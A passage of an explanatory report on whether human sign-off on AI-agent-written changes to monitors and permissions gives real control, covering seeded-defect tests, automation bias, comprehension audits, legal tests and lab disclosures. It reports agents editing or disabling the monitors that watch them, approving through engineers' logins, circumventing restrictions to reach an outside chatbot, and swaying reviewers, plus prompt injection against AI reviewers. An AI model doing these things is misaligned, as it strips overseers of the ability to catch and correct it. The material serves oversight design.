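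In the trial, the influence came from the agent doing the work, whose counterpart in code review is the author of the change, not an AI reviewer. So hiding the AI reviewer's comments doesn't remove this influence, because the human reviewer still reads the author's description. Unlike the analysts, the human reviewer arrives after the work is finished, and so has spent less time with the agent but also knows less about the options it rejected.

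The weaker effect on the final recommendation suggests that before any agent proposes a new threshold, the team could write down what would justify one, such as "no real alert from the past 90 days would be lost". The reviewer can then check whether the proposal meets that criterion instead of judging the agent's argument for it. The team should also specify how to count real alerts, because the agents in the trial had the most influence over choices of that kind.

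### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system without checking it enough. A person reviewing code may accept an AI's mistaken comment, or take a lack of AI comments as proof that the code is sound.

An opinion column in The Straits Times, *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, cites an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments by Walter Quattrociocchi and colleagues, in which 3,132 people answered hard questions and could always say they didn't know. When the researchers showed them deliberately wrong AI suggestions, people admitted ignorance far less often. Their accuracy fell to about a third of the level without AI, while their confidence almost doubled. Paying for correct answers and penalizing wrong ones reduced the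 effect only slightly.

These tasks are very different from code review. The AI suggestions in the second set of experiments were also always wrong, whereas a good AI reviewer is usually right.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed code revision. Labeling the revision as human-written or AI-written made no detectable difference, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Keeping changes small may therefore improve review more than marking them as AI-written. In another experiment the paper cites, people who used an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure.

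Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written changes. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, asking each the same questions about both kinds of change:

| Response | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Would block approval if still uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Consider their own reasoning through critical cases sufficient evidence | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Would pause if ownership were unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |

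Another 61.1% said they require more evidence for AI-written changes. But these standards are self-reported, and in Yu and colleagues' repository data, approval rates for agents' changes rose with experience. The answers are more useful as a list of what reviewers need, including a clear owner and a way to distinguish what a person has verified from an agent's unverified claims.

### Should people still inspect code?

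Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that companies should stop requiring a person to review most changes. He writes that agents can find defects, enforce standards and explain code to colleagues more cheaply than people can, and without getting tired. He calls pairing AI authors with compulsory human reviewers a "dead end", because people can't keep up with the volume and end up approving whatever looks plausible and passes its tests. He proposes that independent agents review the code instead, and that people step in only when an agent is uncertain or a change exceeds a set level of risk.

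His account of the problem fits much of the evidence on review times and habituation. The case for his proposed solution is weaker, partly because he presents no new data. Much of his evidence that agents are capable comes from benchmarks in which they fix known problems, which is a different task from finding unreported ones. He also describes agent reviews as "instantaneous, deterministic, and auditable", but Anthropic's take 20 minutes on average, and Clinton calls agents non-deterministic.

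Others think people must keep the final decision because someone has to answer for it. Rahman and colleagues want every AI-written change to have a person who can back up the claims made for it. Clinton writes that human accountability remains central even for code that Claude reviews and merges. Amazon has reportedly told junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, according to a column in The Straits Times. The column also warns that such rules can create what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", in which a person with little real control takes the blame when an automated system fails.

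The two sides are closer on oversight code than they seem, because Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes. He also concedes two problems that are especially serious for oversight code. Models from the same family may share blind spots when writing and reviewing code, and text hidden in a change can manipulate an AI reviewer, an attack called prompt injection that has no complete defense. An agent may write a change to the monitor that is supposed to watch it, including both the code and the description that the AI reviewer reads. The same monitor may also watch the reviewer. If neither agent is trustworthy enough to run without a monitor, their agreement isn't enough to justify weakening the monitor.

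However, under the usual case for a human decision, AI searches for faults and people judge purpose and acceptable risk. The trial suggests that an agent can easily sway experts on such judgment calls, which weakens the case. A person who decides on a threshold after reading only the agent's argument may add little judgment of their own.

For oversight code, it is probably best to let AI reviewers block changes but never approve them, and to require review by a person who forms a view before seeing the AI's. An AI may well be better than a tired engineer at working out everything an account could do with four permissions. But the company should decide whether any account should have that much power, through a person it can hold responsible.

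### Recording a judgment first

*AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that the trial's researchers suggest agents ask for the user's own view first, or present the best case for both options. A review tool could apply the first idea by hiding the AI reviewer's findings until the human reviewer has recorded a provisional verdict and their main concern. The human reviewer would then see the findings and give a final verdict, and the tool would keep both verdicts.

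For seeded changes, these records show which faults the person found alone, which the AI found, and which both missed, so the team can fill in the earlier table of 100 seeds with its own results. For ordinary changes, the records show how often reviewers change their minds and in which direction.

People can commit to a view and still switch, as the 60% switching rate in the trial shows. Many switches will be correct because the AI has found a real problem. The dangerous case is a reviewer who was going to refuse the change but approves it because the AI found nothing. Before the change can merge, the team can require that reviewer to name a fact that answered their concern, such as the result of a log search.

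This procedure loses the time AI-first review was supposed to save, because the reviewer has to read the whole change without help. The example team has time to do this for its current 20 changes a week. If the volume tripled, the team could keep the procedure for changes to permissions and approval rules, and for a random sample of the rest.

Reviewers can also form a view before reading the author's description. For a threshold change, they would first look at the old and new values and the affected sessions, then read the agent's explanation.

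Using a different model to review may reduce shared blind spots. Clinton says that Anthropic's specialized review agents "do not share biases and blindspots", but he gives no data, and separate instructions may not be enough if the agents run on the same model. A team can test whether two AI reviewers share blind spots by giving them the same seeds. If each misses 20% and their misses are independent, about 4% of the seeds should get past both. If 15% get past both, the second reviewer adds little.

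## Deciding whether sign-off still amounts to control

After a team has measured its approvals, review times, reviewers' comments and refusals, and catch rate, someone has to decide what the results mean together. Averaging the results would hide problems, because a good result on one of the four claims behind an approval can't make up for the failure of another.

### Testing the four claims

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | Evidence that refutes it |
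|---|---|---|
| An account recorded the approval | Every merge passes the approval test, and no setting changed outside review | An oversight change took effect without approval of its final version |
| A person made the decision | A human account approved, using credentials that agents can't reach | A transcript shows an agent deciding to approve |
| That person examined the change well enough to notice a serious fault | Reviewers catch nearly all seeded defects and send back few sound changes | Reviewers miss many seeded defects, or approve too fast to have opened the change |
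| A refusal would have stopped the change | Refused changes stayed out, and a trial attempt to merge one failed | A refused change took effect anyway |

If any one of the claims is refuted, sign-off no longer amounts to control. How many changes this affects depends on the claim. If a change was merged without approval, sign-off can't be counted as control over that change or any other that could have gone in by the same route. If an agent used an engineer's login, no approval made with that login counts until someone establishes who made it. If the catch rate is low, none of the group's approvals count, because nobody can tell which changes the reviewers examined properly.

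Often the evidence will neither support nor refute a claim. For an oversight system, the team should treat such a claim as failed until it finds out more, because otherwise a team that never gathered evidence would always pass.

Teams should check the approvals and try to merge a refused change before running a seeding test, because those checks take a day or two and a seeding test takes three months. If agents can merge their own changes, sign-off doesn't amount to control, and the team can fix that before planting any defects.

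The results also combine into a rough estimate of how many serious faults the process stops:

share stopped = h × d × b

Here h is the share of changes on which a person decides, d is the share of serious faults those people catch, and b is the share of refusals that hold. If each is 90%, the process stops only 73% of serious faults.

### Why the catch rate outweighs the other measures

A perfect score on seeded defects is hard to get by luck. If reviewers caught 60% of defects, they would have about a 1 in 2.7 million chance of catching all 29 seeded ones. A low comment rate is much weaker evidence against reviewers, because careful reviewers of sound changes may have little to write.

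The other measures can't make up for a poor catch rate either. Suppose reviewers spend 40 minutes on each change, comment on 90% of them and send back 20%, but catch only 18 of 30 seeds. They are clearly working hard, but they still miss 40% of plain mistakes. More effort may not be enough, since many people in the 2021 experiment missed the planted vulnerability even after learning that there was one.

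A high catch rate deserves this weight only if people gave the verdicts, the seeds resembled real mistakes, and reviewers did not recognize them as tests. Very low results on the other measures are a good reason to check these conditions. For example, if reviewers caught every seed in a median of 20 seconds, the list of seeds has probably leaked.

### Formal and real authority

The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) makes a similar distinction between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which is effective control over decisions. In its model, a subordinate (the agent) proposes projects to a boss (the principal), who can always overrule the subordinate. But the subordinate has real authority when the boss knows little about the options, because the boss will then approve the proposal rather than choose an alternative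 that might be worse.

When the boss has formal authority, their expected payoff is

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − cost of learning.

E is the chance that the boss learns what each project is worth, and e is the chance that the subordinate does. B is the value of the boss's preferred project, and α is the fraction of that value the boss can expect from the subordinate's favorite. Raising E gains the boss B × (1 − eα) per unit, before the cost of learning. This gain shrinks as e rises, so the boss has less reason to look at projects when the subordinate is better at finding good ones. For example, if α is 0.9 and e rises from 0.5 to 0.95, the gain falls from 0.55B to about 0.15B.

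Reviewers can drift toward rubber-stamping without being lazy. If one oversight change in 500 has a serious fault, approving everything unread does more good than harm on average, unless the fault does at least 499 times as much harm as a sound change does good. Aghion and Tirole add that overload and urgency shift real authority to subordinates.

The model is theoretical and describes people in organizations, not software agents. It also assumes that the subordinate's favorite project is worth something to the boss, so α is above zero. A company can't assume this about changes to its oversight system, which exists partly in case an agent's aims conflict with the company's.

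### Legal tests of human involvement

European data-protection law has had to distinguish real human decisions from token ones. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as refusing a benefit. A company could try to escape the rule by having an employee approve every automated recommendation. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data-protection authority (AEPD), repeats the European guidelines that oversight must be more than "a token gesture" and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

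British law has a similar test. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office explains in *Meaningful human involvement* that human involvement must be active, not a "rubber stamp". A draft of its guidance, which the law firm Burges Salmon summarizes in *Automated decision making*, has four conditions. The reviewer must look at the decision while it can still change, have the power to alter it, have enough training to understand the system, and take the relevant data into account. For a new alert threshold, the relevant data would include the sessions that would no longer trigger an alert, so reading only the edit would not be enough.

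The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, gives the most detailed guidance for designing a review process. It suggests counting how often people overrule an algorithm, but only as a starting point for further investigation. It also suggests "mystery shopping", another name for seeding, which means deliberately introducing misleading data or results to see whether people notice. The final version, published in July 2025, calls for monitoring measures that include override rates, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025).

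The Dutch draft also describes how formal power can fail in practice. Staff at Polish employment offices could correct an algorithm's profiles of jobseekers but seldom did. Their handbook warned that the system recorded every correction, and one adviser recalled a trainer saying the ministry would check and staff would have to explain themselves. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* describes advisers with the same kind of power who often couldn't use it because of heavy workloads, poor training and pressure from their organization. A team testing the fourth claim should therefore ask both whether the software let people hold up a change and what happened to the last few who did.

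Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Companies must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse their output. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* adds that overseers need competence, training and authority. But Article 14 doesn't set a catch rate or a test for automation bias. Companies don't yet have to meet the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The new start dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

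None of these rules was written for internal code review. The GDPR and the UK rules protect people from automated decisions about them, and a change to a monitor's alert threshold is not usually such a decision. A company can use their tests for its code review, but passing them wouldn't make the review compliant with these laws or show that reviewers catch faults.

### Comprehension audits

A reviewer can catch a planted mistake without understanding the system around it. Bodkin and colleagues propose testing that understanding directly with "comprehension audits". Independent auditors ask the people responsible for a piece of AI-written work to explain it, much as examiners question a student about a thesis.

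The auditors choose an important component, experiment or modification, which may consist of hundreds of separate changes. They select some work at random and some because other measures, such as falling comment rates, suggest that people have stopped paying attention. They study the work without telling the people responsible, then call a meeting at short notice so those people have little time to cram.

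The meeting lasts up to about 90 minutes. Participants may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyze it or answer questions. They must disclose anything they learned after finishing the work, because the audit tests what they understood at the time. They need to thoroughly understand the design, the code's behavior and the process they followed, and to know the results well. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does.

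The auditors then give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. One critical gap means a failure, and nothing that depends on the work can be released until the people responsible show that they understand it. After repeated failures, their unit loses permission to release anything and must withdraw affected releases. They can appeal, but the restrictions stay in place in the meantime. If the meeting doesn't take place in time, the work is on hold until it does.

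The proposal uses an invented case to show why follow-up questions matter. A team has built a program that tests many versions of a model and automatically promotes the best one. Every change to the program has passed its tests and received a human review. The team lead explains the design well and says the program excludes any test run that stops early. The auditor asks to see that part of the code and finds that it instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. An unfinished run could therefore win, and nobody on the team knows whether one has.

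Audits can reveal problems that seeding misses, because seeds cover only the mistakes the test lead thought of, while an auditor can pursue any unexpected answer. An auditor can also review ten small changes together, which matters if each is harmless alone but combined they stop a monitor from covering one type of session.

But an audit doesn't show whether a reviewer would notice a fault during routine review. As proposed, it also tests the group's understanding, so only one participant needs to be able to answer each question. The engineer who directed the agent might answer everything even if the person who approved the change had read none of it. Auditors who want to test sign-off should question the approver separately.

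Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, or roughly 45 auditor hours and 7 staff hours per audit, not counting the auditors' initial training. They chose 22 because it gives a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if 10% of the company's work would fail. If the example team had time for only three audits a quarter, its chance each quarter would be 27% at the same failure rate.

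Nobody has yet reported trying these audits at a frontier AI company. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that their grading rules need refinement, and want to see whether two auditors grading separately agree at least 90% of the time. They also concede that if a pilot found no problems, they couldn't tell whether the staff understood their work or the audit had failed to detect that they didn't. One way to find out would be to include a few volunteers who had only skimmed the work they were explaining. If they passed, the audit would be too easy.

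### Verdicts on two teams

The example team's results for its 12 weeks are below, next to those of a second invented team with the same number of changes.

| | Example team | Second team |
|---|---|---|
| Changes reviewed | 240 | 240 |
| Approvals of unknown origin | 24 | 0 |
| Median active review time | 4 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Changes with a substantive human comment | 48 (20%) | 10 (4%) |
| Changes rejected | 12 (5%) | 3 (1.25%) |
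| Seeded defects caught | 18 of 30 | 29 of 29 |

Suppose both teams had decided in advance that their reviewers must catch at least 90% of serious faults. Suppose also that, at both teams, refused changes stayed out of the shared code and trial attempts to merge them failed.

At the example team, every merge passed the approval test, so the first claim holds for changes in the repository. The second holds for 204 approvals if the list of credentials is complete, and is unknown for 24. The third fails, because even the top of the confidence interval for the catch rate, 77%, is well below 90%. The fourth is in doubt, because an agent with access to an engineer's login might get approval for a change that another reviewer had refused.

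Sign-off at the example team does not amount to control. If people gave all 30 verdicts on the seeds and nobody reviewed the 24 changes, the process stops about 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of serious faults. That makes it a useful filter, but the company shouldn't describe it as human control of its oversight system.

A shortage of scheduled hours doesn't seem to be the main cause of the failure, because the reviewers have 36 minutes for each change but typically spend four with it open. They may be doing other work in the remaining time, checking logs outside the review tool, or trusting the agents' descriptions. The team should ask them before it hires anyone.

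The second team looks worse on comments and rejections, but its catch rate is at least 90%, with 95% confidence. Its reviewers might approve quickly and rarely comment or reject because they built the monitor themselves and because the team's agents test each change against past logs before submitting it, which leaves fewer flaws to find.

A perfect score from five-minute reviews is still worth checking. Suppose the reviewers say they suspected that five of the seeded faults were tests. Catching all of the other 24 supports a catch rate of at least 88%, slightly below the target. If agents can't use the reviewers' logins, the team can reasonably say that its sign-off amounts to control for the kinds of fault it tested, but it should keep testing.

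### Where to set the threshold

A 90% target needs a justification. One way to choose a target is to decide how often the company could tolerate a serious fault getting through review. If such a fault arrives every A weeks, and the company will accept one getting through every T weeks, then reviewers must catch at least

d = 1 − A / T.

The example team expects a serious fault about every 25 weeks. If agents tripled their output at the same quality, it would expect one about every eight weeks.

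| One serious fault gets through at most every | Catch rate needed at 20 changes a week | Catch rate needed at 60 changes a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 52% | 84% |
| 2 years | 76% | 92% |
| 5 years | 90% | 97% |
| 10 years | 95% | 98% |

A catch rate that was adequate last year can therefore become inadequate without any change in how people review. The weak point in the calculation is the example team's assumed rate of one serious fault in 500 changes, so a company should repeat it with a rate several times higher. It can accept a lower catch rate where an independent safeguard, such as a second monitor that agents can't edit, would limit the damage from missed faults.

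A threshold also needs a rule for uncertain results. With 30 seeds and a 90% target, a reasonable rule would be:

| Seeds caught | Result |
|---|---|
| 30 | Supports 90% |
| 24 to 29 | Undecided |
| 23 or fewer | Refutes 90% |

If the true catch rate were 90%, reviewers would catch 23 or fewer of the 30 only about 3% of the time. But good reviewers will often get an undecided result, because even with a true catch rate of 95%, they would catch all 30 only 21% of the time. A team with an undecided result should continue under extra safeguards, such as a second reviewer for changes to permissions, while it collects more results.

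Reviewers shouldn't set the threshold, because they would be setting their own pass mark, and neither should managers whose deadlines depend on the result. The executive responsible for the oversight system could propose it, and someone outside that executive's line of management could approve it before the test begins. *Human review*, part of the guidance from the UK regulator ICO, recommends documenting tolerances for errors, logging overrides with reasons, and reporting test results to senior management. Bodkin and colleagues want thresholds for their audits included in each company's safety framework, the document that says when the company will pause or add safeguards. They note that Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on automation but haven't proposed levels that would trigger limits.

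### What to do after a failure

The example team should stop merging agent-written changes to its oversight system until agents can no longer access the reviewers' credentials and people have reviewed the 24 doubtful approvals. That review takes 14.4 hours, so merging could resume in about two weeks. About 40 new changes would wait in the meantime.

**The team can cut the number and size of changes.** Suppose it then accepts 10 changes a week instead of 20, dropping the less important ones. If the rest are no riskier, a serious fault arrives every 50 weeks. At a 60% catch rate, one gets through every 125 weeks instead of every 62, even if reviewers are no more careful. Like any volume limit, this one should cover the number of lines as well as the number of changes.

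**The team could add a second reviewer.** With half as many changes, two people could each spend 36 minutes on every change without exceeding the team's 144 hours a quarter. If their misses are unrelated, together they catch 84% of faults, and one fault gets through about every six years. That would meet a five-year target, even though 84% is below 90%, because fewer changes bring fewer faults. But if the second reviewer catches only a quarter of what the first misses, one gets through about every three years. Each reviewer may also rely on the other to look. Aghion and Tirole similarly argue that spreading the benefits of intervention among several superiors gives each less reason to intervene. Each reviewer should record a verdict before seeing the other's.

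**The team should re-review past approvals.** The reviewers probably missed about five faults, not all of them serious, in the 228 changes they approved. Reviewing them all again would take 137 hours, nearly a full quarter's review time, so the team should start with changes to permissions, approval rules and log settings. It should use different people where possible, since the original reviewers may miss the same faults again. An AI reviewer can help by searching all 228 changes for problems, as long as the team doesn't treat a change as cleared just because the AI found nothing.

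A retest needs new seeds of similar difficulty. If two people review each of 30 seeds for 36 minutes, the test takes 36 hours of reviewer time, which leaves time for only about 7 real changes a week. The team should not keep retesting until it gets a perfect score. Reviewers with a true catch rate of 90% have a 5% chance of catching 29 out of 29 in one attempt, but about an 18% chance of doing so at least once in four attempts. The team should combine the new results with the old ones unless the review process has changed.

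The rule against punishing reviewers for missed seeds still applies after a failed test. The Dutch Data Protection Authority warns that harsh punishment for mistakes can discourage people from overruling an algorithm, and that monitoring can make them less willing to question it openly. Bodkin and colleagues likewise want audit failures to have consequences for the work and the organization, but not for anyone's performance review.

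### The case against strict thresholds

Holding changes can itself be dangerous. One of the 40 waiting changes might close a security hole or repair a monitor that has stopped recording. Every day that fix waits, agents run with weaker oversight than they would after a quick, imperfect approval. The fix is unlikely to have a serious fault, and the problem it would solve already exists.

Strict rules also encourage people to get around them. An engineer who can't merge a change may edit the setting in a web console, or describe the change as routine maintenance so that it doesn't count as a change to oversight. Agents may get around the rules too, as they did at Manji's startup during an emergency repair. A company could then know less about what is happening to its monitors than it did under a looser rule.

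A threshold may also encourage teams to measure badly, because managers can avoid failing by asking for easier seeds or by never running a test.

These are good reasons to design the rule carefully, but they don't justify ignoring a failed test. Security fixes need an emergency route that stays open during a hold. For example, two named people could approve an urgent change using credentials that agents can't reach, and the change would expire after 72 hours unless it passed a full review. The route should only allow changes that restore or strengthen oversight, such as removing a permission or turning a log back on. Reviewers are most likely to defer to an agent when they are short of time, so the later review matters even if the fix seems to work.

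The team should count every use of this route. If it's used once a month, it is probably working as intended. If it's used five times a week, either people are using it to avoid the hold or the hold is blocking work the company needs. The daily comparison of live and approved settings would reveal edits made through a console.

Counting a missing test as a failure removes the advantage of skipping it. Bodkin and colleagues apply the same rule to audit meetings that don't happen. Easy seeds are harder to prevent, which is another reason to keep the test lead independent.

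There is no evidence yet on whether strict thresholds prevent more harm than they cause through delay. The answer probably depends on the type of change. Delaying a tidier alert message by two weeks does almost no harm, but waiting that long to remove an agent's access to production passwords could be worse than many of the faults that review is meant to catch.

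## What laboratories disclose and outsiders can verify

A company can test whether sign-off gives people real control by checking its approvals and planting faults for reviewers to catch. Outside regulators, customers and researchers usually have only what the company tells them. Anthropic and OpenAI have published a fair amount about how AI monitors watch their agents, much less about the people who check what the monitors flag, and very little about how well people review code changes.

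### Published figures on human review

Most of the figures concern transcripts. At Anthropic, for example, people read about 50 transcripts each week out of about 100,000 that its monitors flag. Before a person sees anything, software filters the flags and an AI condenses the transcripts in stages, summarizing its own summaries. Anthropic states in its August 2026 Risk Report, quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, that it "did not run extensive evaluations of the recursive summarization and human review steps". So the company probably has no good estimate of how often a summary leaves out the important part, or how often a reviewer dismisses a real problem.

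OpenAI described its monitoring system in a March 2026 post, *How We Monitor Internal Coding Agents for Misalignment*. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the post lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. They also note that OpenAI claims to monitor its models in "most" settings, so reviewers would have no flags to read in the rest.

Pistillo and colleagues give no figures for human review at Google DeepMind or Meta. They cite a Google DeepMind plan from June 2026 as evidence that AI monitors do most of the reviewing and pass possible problems on to people. Meta has published more about code approval, since its RADAR paper counts the changes that merged without human review. That count doesn't measure how well people review the rest.

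Anthropic's disclosures about code are harder to interpret. Its February 2026 Risk Report has separate sections on monitoring pull requests and Claude Code use, but monitoring a pull request isn't the same as approving it. Neither Clinton's account of strict human approval nor the company's figures on review comments show how many faults people catch.

The newest statement is in a filing dated 2 November 2026 for Anthropic's stock offering. The company is considering requiring "human review and approval of certain decisions" as agents take on more research, but Pistillo and colleagues point out that it hasn't said which decisions.

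### What METR could see

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and their developers, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. Its October 2026 review covers the part of the August report that deals with misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Pistillo and colleagues cite this review as their source for Anthropic's acknowledgment that there are "simple ways to disable monitoring".

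If an agent disables a monitor, the people who read the monitor's flags won't see the ones it would have raised. Careful review could prevent this, but only if the agent can't disable the monitor without submitting a change that a person must approve.

METR has had access to evidence that the public doesn't get. For a pilot review in October 2025, Anthropic gave METR written answers, interviews with key employees, and existing internal documents, including an unredacted draft of the company's own internal review. For the February 2026 report, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists five passages missing from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions.

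METR (2026) also published two reviews of that section, one of the text it first received and one that anticipated Anthropic's revisions. An appendix explains how they differ, so readers can see how METR's opinion changed as the company revised its text.

Such access has limits. METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research was the most extensive independent assessment so far, according to Pistillo and colleagues. But redactions removed most of the decisive evidence, and a planned check on how much computing power went to safety was dropped from the scope midway. Even full access to the company's documents wouldn't have produced a catch rate for human reviewers unless somebody had run the test.

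### Tracing faults back to their reviews

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan et al.) proposes 14 measures that would help track the gap between needed and actual oversight. Two of them could show whether review works.

One metric comes from testing the company's whole oversight process. In an isolated copy of the working environment, testers instruct an AI system to take harmful actions, such as sabotaging an experiment or manipulating evaluation results. The company then reports what percentage of these actions its oversight detected, in total and by type of task. Chan and colleagues classify the result as a measure of capacity because it shows what a company can catch under test conditions. It doesn't show whether AI systems would attempt such actions unprompted, or how carefully reviewers work on an ordinary day.

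The other is a retrospective, which starts from defects and works backwards. The company takes random samples of agents' output, such as pull requests and analyses of experiments, and records:

- whether a person reviewed each item, and how
- how much AI helped with that review
- what defects the item had, and how serious they were
- whether anyone found each defect during review, after review, or only once the item was in use

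It then reports how common defects were at each level of review and how long they took to find.

Retrospectives can mislead if the riskiest changes get the most careful review. These figures are invented:

| | Faulty after full review | Faulty after a quick look |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to permissions | 9 of 90 (10%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Changes to the wording of alerts | 0 of 10 | 2 of 90 (2%) |
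| All changes | 9 of 100 (9%) | 4 of 100 (4%) |

The rows above the bottom one suggest that full review does more good than harm. The bottom row suggests the opposite because most of the fully reviewed changes were of the riskier kind. A company should compare levels of review only among similar changes.

The main difficulty with oversight systems is finding their defects. In 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed that a setting meant only for internal use had stopped harmful requests from being blocked in its contractors' traffic. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the same setting switched off logging, so flagged messages never reached a reviewer. Anthropic later ran a Claude model over everything people had typed during the affected period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's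 own teams.

In a retrospective on this case, investigators would ask who approved using that setting for contractors and whether the approver knew that it also turned off the logging. They would then look for other changes the same process had let through. Waiting for complaints wouldn't have exposed the fault, because it removed the records that would have revealed it.

Chan and colleagues expect retrospectives to take more effort than any of their other measures of oversight. They suggest that companies start with easier ones, such as records of how staff spend their time and lists of what agents may do with and without approval. They also warn that an approval on such a list may be perfunctory in practice. A company that used only the easier measures could report who must approve what without learning whether the people approving changes catch problems.

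### Flaws that get past monitors and people

Apollo Research has tested AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI by planting flaws in real transcripts of agents' work. According to Pistillo and colleagues, nobody has published a comparable test of the people behind those monitors. Apollo would benefit from rules that require more of the tests it carries out. The closest published result is probably Anthropic's test of permission prompts, which used paid testers rather than a company's own reviewers.

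Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies report the share of seeded flaws that neither the monitors nor the people catch. The flaws would appear across all of the agents' activity, including code changes, so the measure could test sign-off as well as transcript review. It would also count flaws in places the monitors don't cover.

The definition needs tightening. Suppose a company plants 100 flaws, and people find only flaws that a monitor has flagged:

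| Stage | Flaws remaining |
|---|---|
| Planted | 100 |
| In activity that a monitor covers | 95 |
| Flagged by the monitor | 76 |
| Passed to a person after filtering | 60 |
| Recognized by that person as a problem | 54 |

As worded, the measure counts the 24 flaws that neither a monitor nor a person identified. Another 22 flaws set off a flag that nobody read or a reviewer dismissed. If the purpose is to know whether someone would have stopped the problem, the company missed 46 flaws.

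The same test also yields several very different figures, all accurate. The reviewers recognized 90% of the flaws they saw, the monitor flagged 80% of the flaws in its coverage, and the whole process caught 54%. A company that published only the 90% would be telling the truth about its reviewers but leaving out most of the failures.

#### Time to review and fix

Another proposed measure is the time it takes people to deal with a problem. Pistillo and colleagues divide it into the time from an agent's action to a flag, from the flag to a review, and from the review to a fix. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed an incident in which an agent got around its restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. A monitor flagged the behavior within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI ended the run 2.5 hours after that.

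If those intervals followed one another, the response took 2 hours and 48 minutes, and nearly 90% of it came after a person had started looking. Pistillo and colleagues infer from OpenAI's report on a different incident that staff are expected to pause such activity within 30 minutes unless the flag is a false alarm. Unless someone paused the agent before ending the run, the response took about five times that long. A company that reported only how long a person took to open the flag would report 18 minutes.

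Anthropic's August report instead gives a general figure, that human reviews "almost always happen within a week" of the transcript. That may be fast enough for studying how agents behave, but it would be slow for stopping an agent.

A sudden rise in flags would lengthen the delays. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags. At 50 a week, people would need 100 weeks to read them all, though a company would presumably move faster in an emergency. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that governments treat growing delays as a sign that human review is overloaded.

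The measure starts when a monitor flags an incident, so it can leave out the worst cases. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress wrote that the earliest of several incidents in the company's evaluations went undetected for about three months. The letter adds that Anthropic began checking its evaluation transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. If a company averages only the incidents its monitors flag, a failure like this one won't affect the average.

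#### Flawed proposals that people override

Pistillo and colleagues want companies to list the most consequential decisions they reserve for people and to disclose any that an agent made anyway. They would also test the people who make these decisions by having agents submit deliberately flawed proposals and counting how many the people override. Because the reserved decisions could include weakening the oversight of agents, this proposal comes closest to testing sign-off. If the example team's oversight changes were all reserved decisions, its override rate would be 60%, the share of seeded defects its reviewers caught.

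The proposed measure does not include how often reviewers flag sound proposals as flawed. Changes to monitors and permissions are frequent enough for a useful test, but a company may approve only a few large training runs a year, too few to plant 30 flawed proposals among them.

### What the rules require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, comes closest to covering this subject. It requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including the risk of "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms" (quoted in Chan et al.). A company could probably comply by describing its approval process without giving any figure for how well it works. New York's law, signed in December 2025, requires safety and security protocols, which could cover human review in the same general way.

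In a report to the governor dated 16 November 2026, the California Government Operations Agency recommended that companies also be required to report how autonomously their agents work, according to Pistillo and colleagues. Anthropic already does this voluntarily. It reports that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, meaning that agents do most of a task while people supervise, correct and approve the results. This classification assumes that people approve the work, so mandatory reporting would show how much work depends on approval, but not whether the people approving it notice faults.

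Outside checks are becoming more common. California approved a law on independent verification organizations in September 2026, and a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would give them a role too. The White House accord that six technology companies signed on 29 September covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so its value for human review will depend on what the companies ask their auditors to examine. An auditor who checks only whether an approval process exists could give a favorable opinion of the example team.

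Pistillo and colleagues conclude that existing and proposed rules largely do not require companies to make specific disclosures about how much of their AI research they have delegated to agents. They want the US government's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to set up a task force to write a reporting standard quickly. Companies could then report to the government in confidence, publish the information in reports the law already requires, or do both.

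### What an auditor should ask for

An auditor needs the records behind a company's figures, because a company can make any of the usual measures look better without lying.

| What to ask for | How the figure could flatter the company | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Share of oversight changes approved by people | Agents approve through people's logins, or console edits go uncounted | The live settings on a day the auditor picks, against the approved ones |
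| Review time | The company gives elapsed time | Viewing events for a random sample of reviews |
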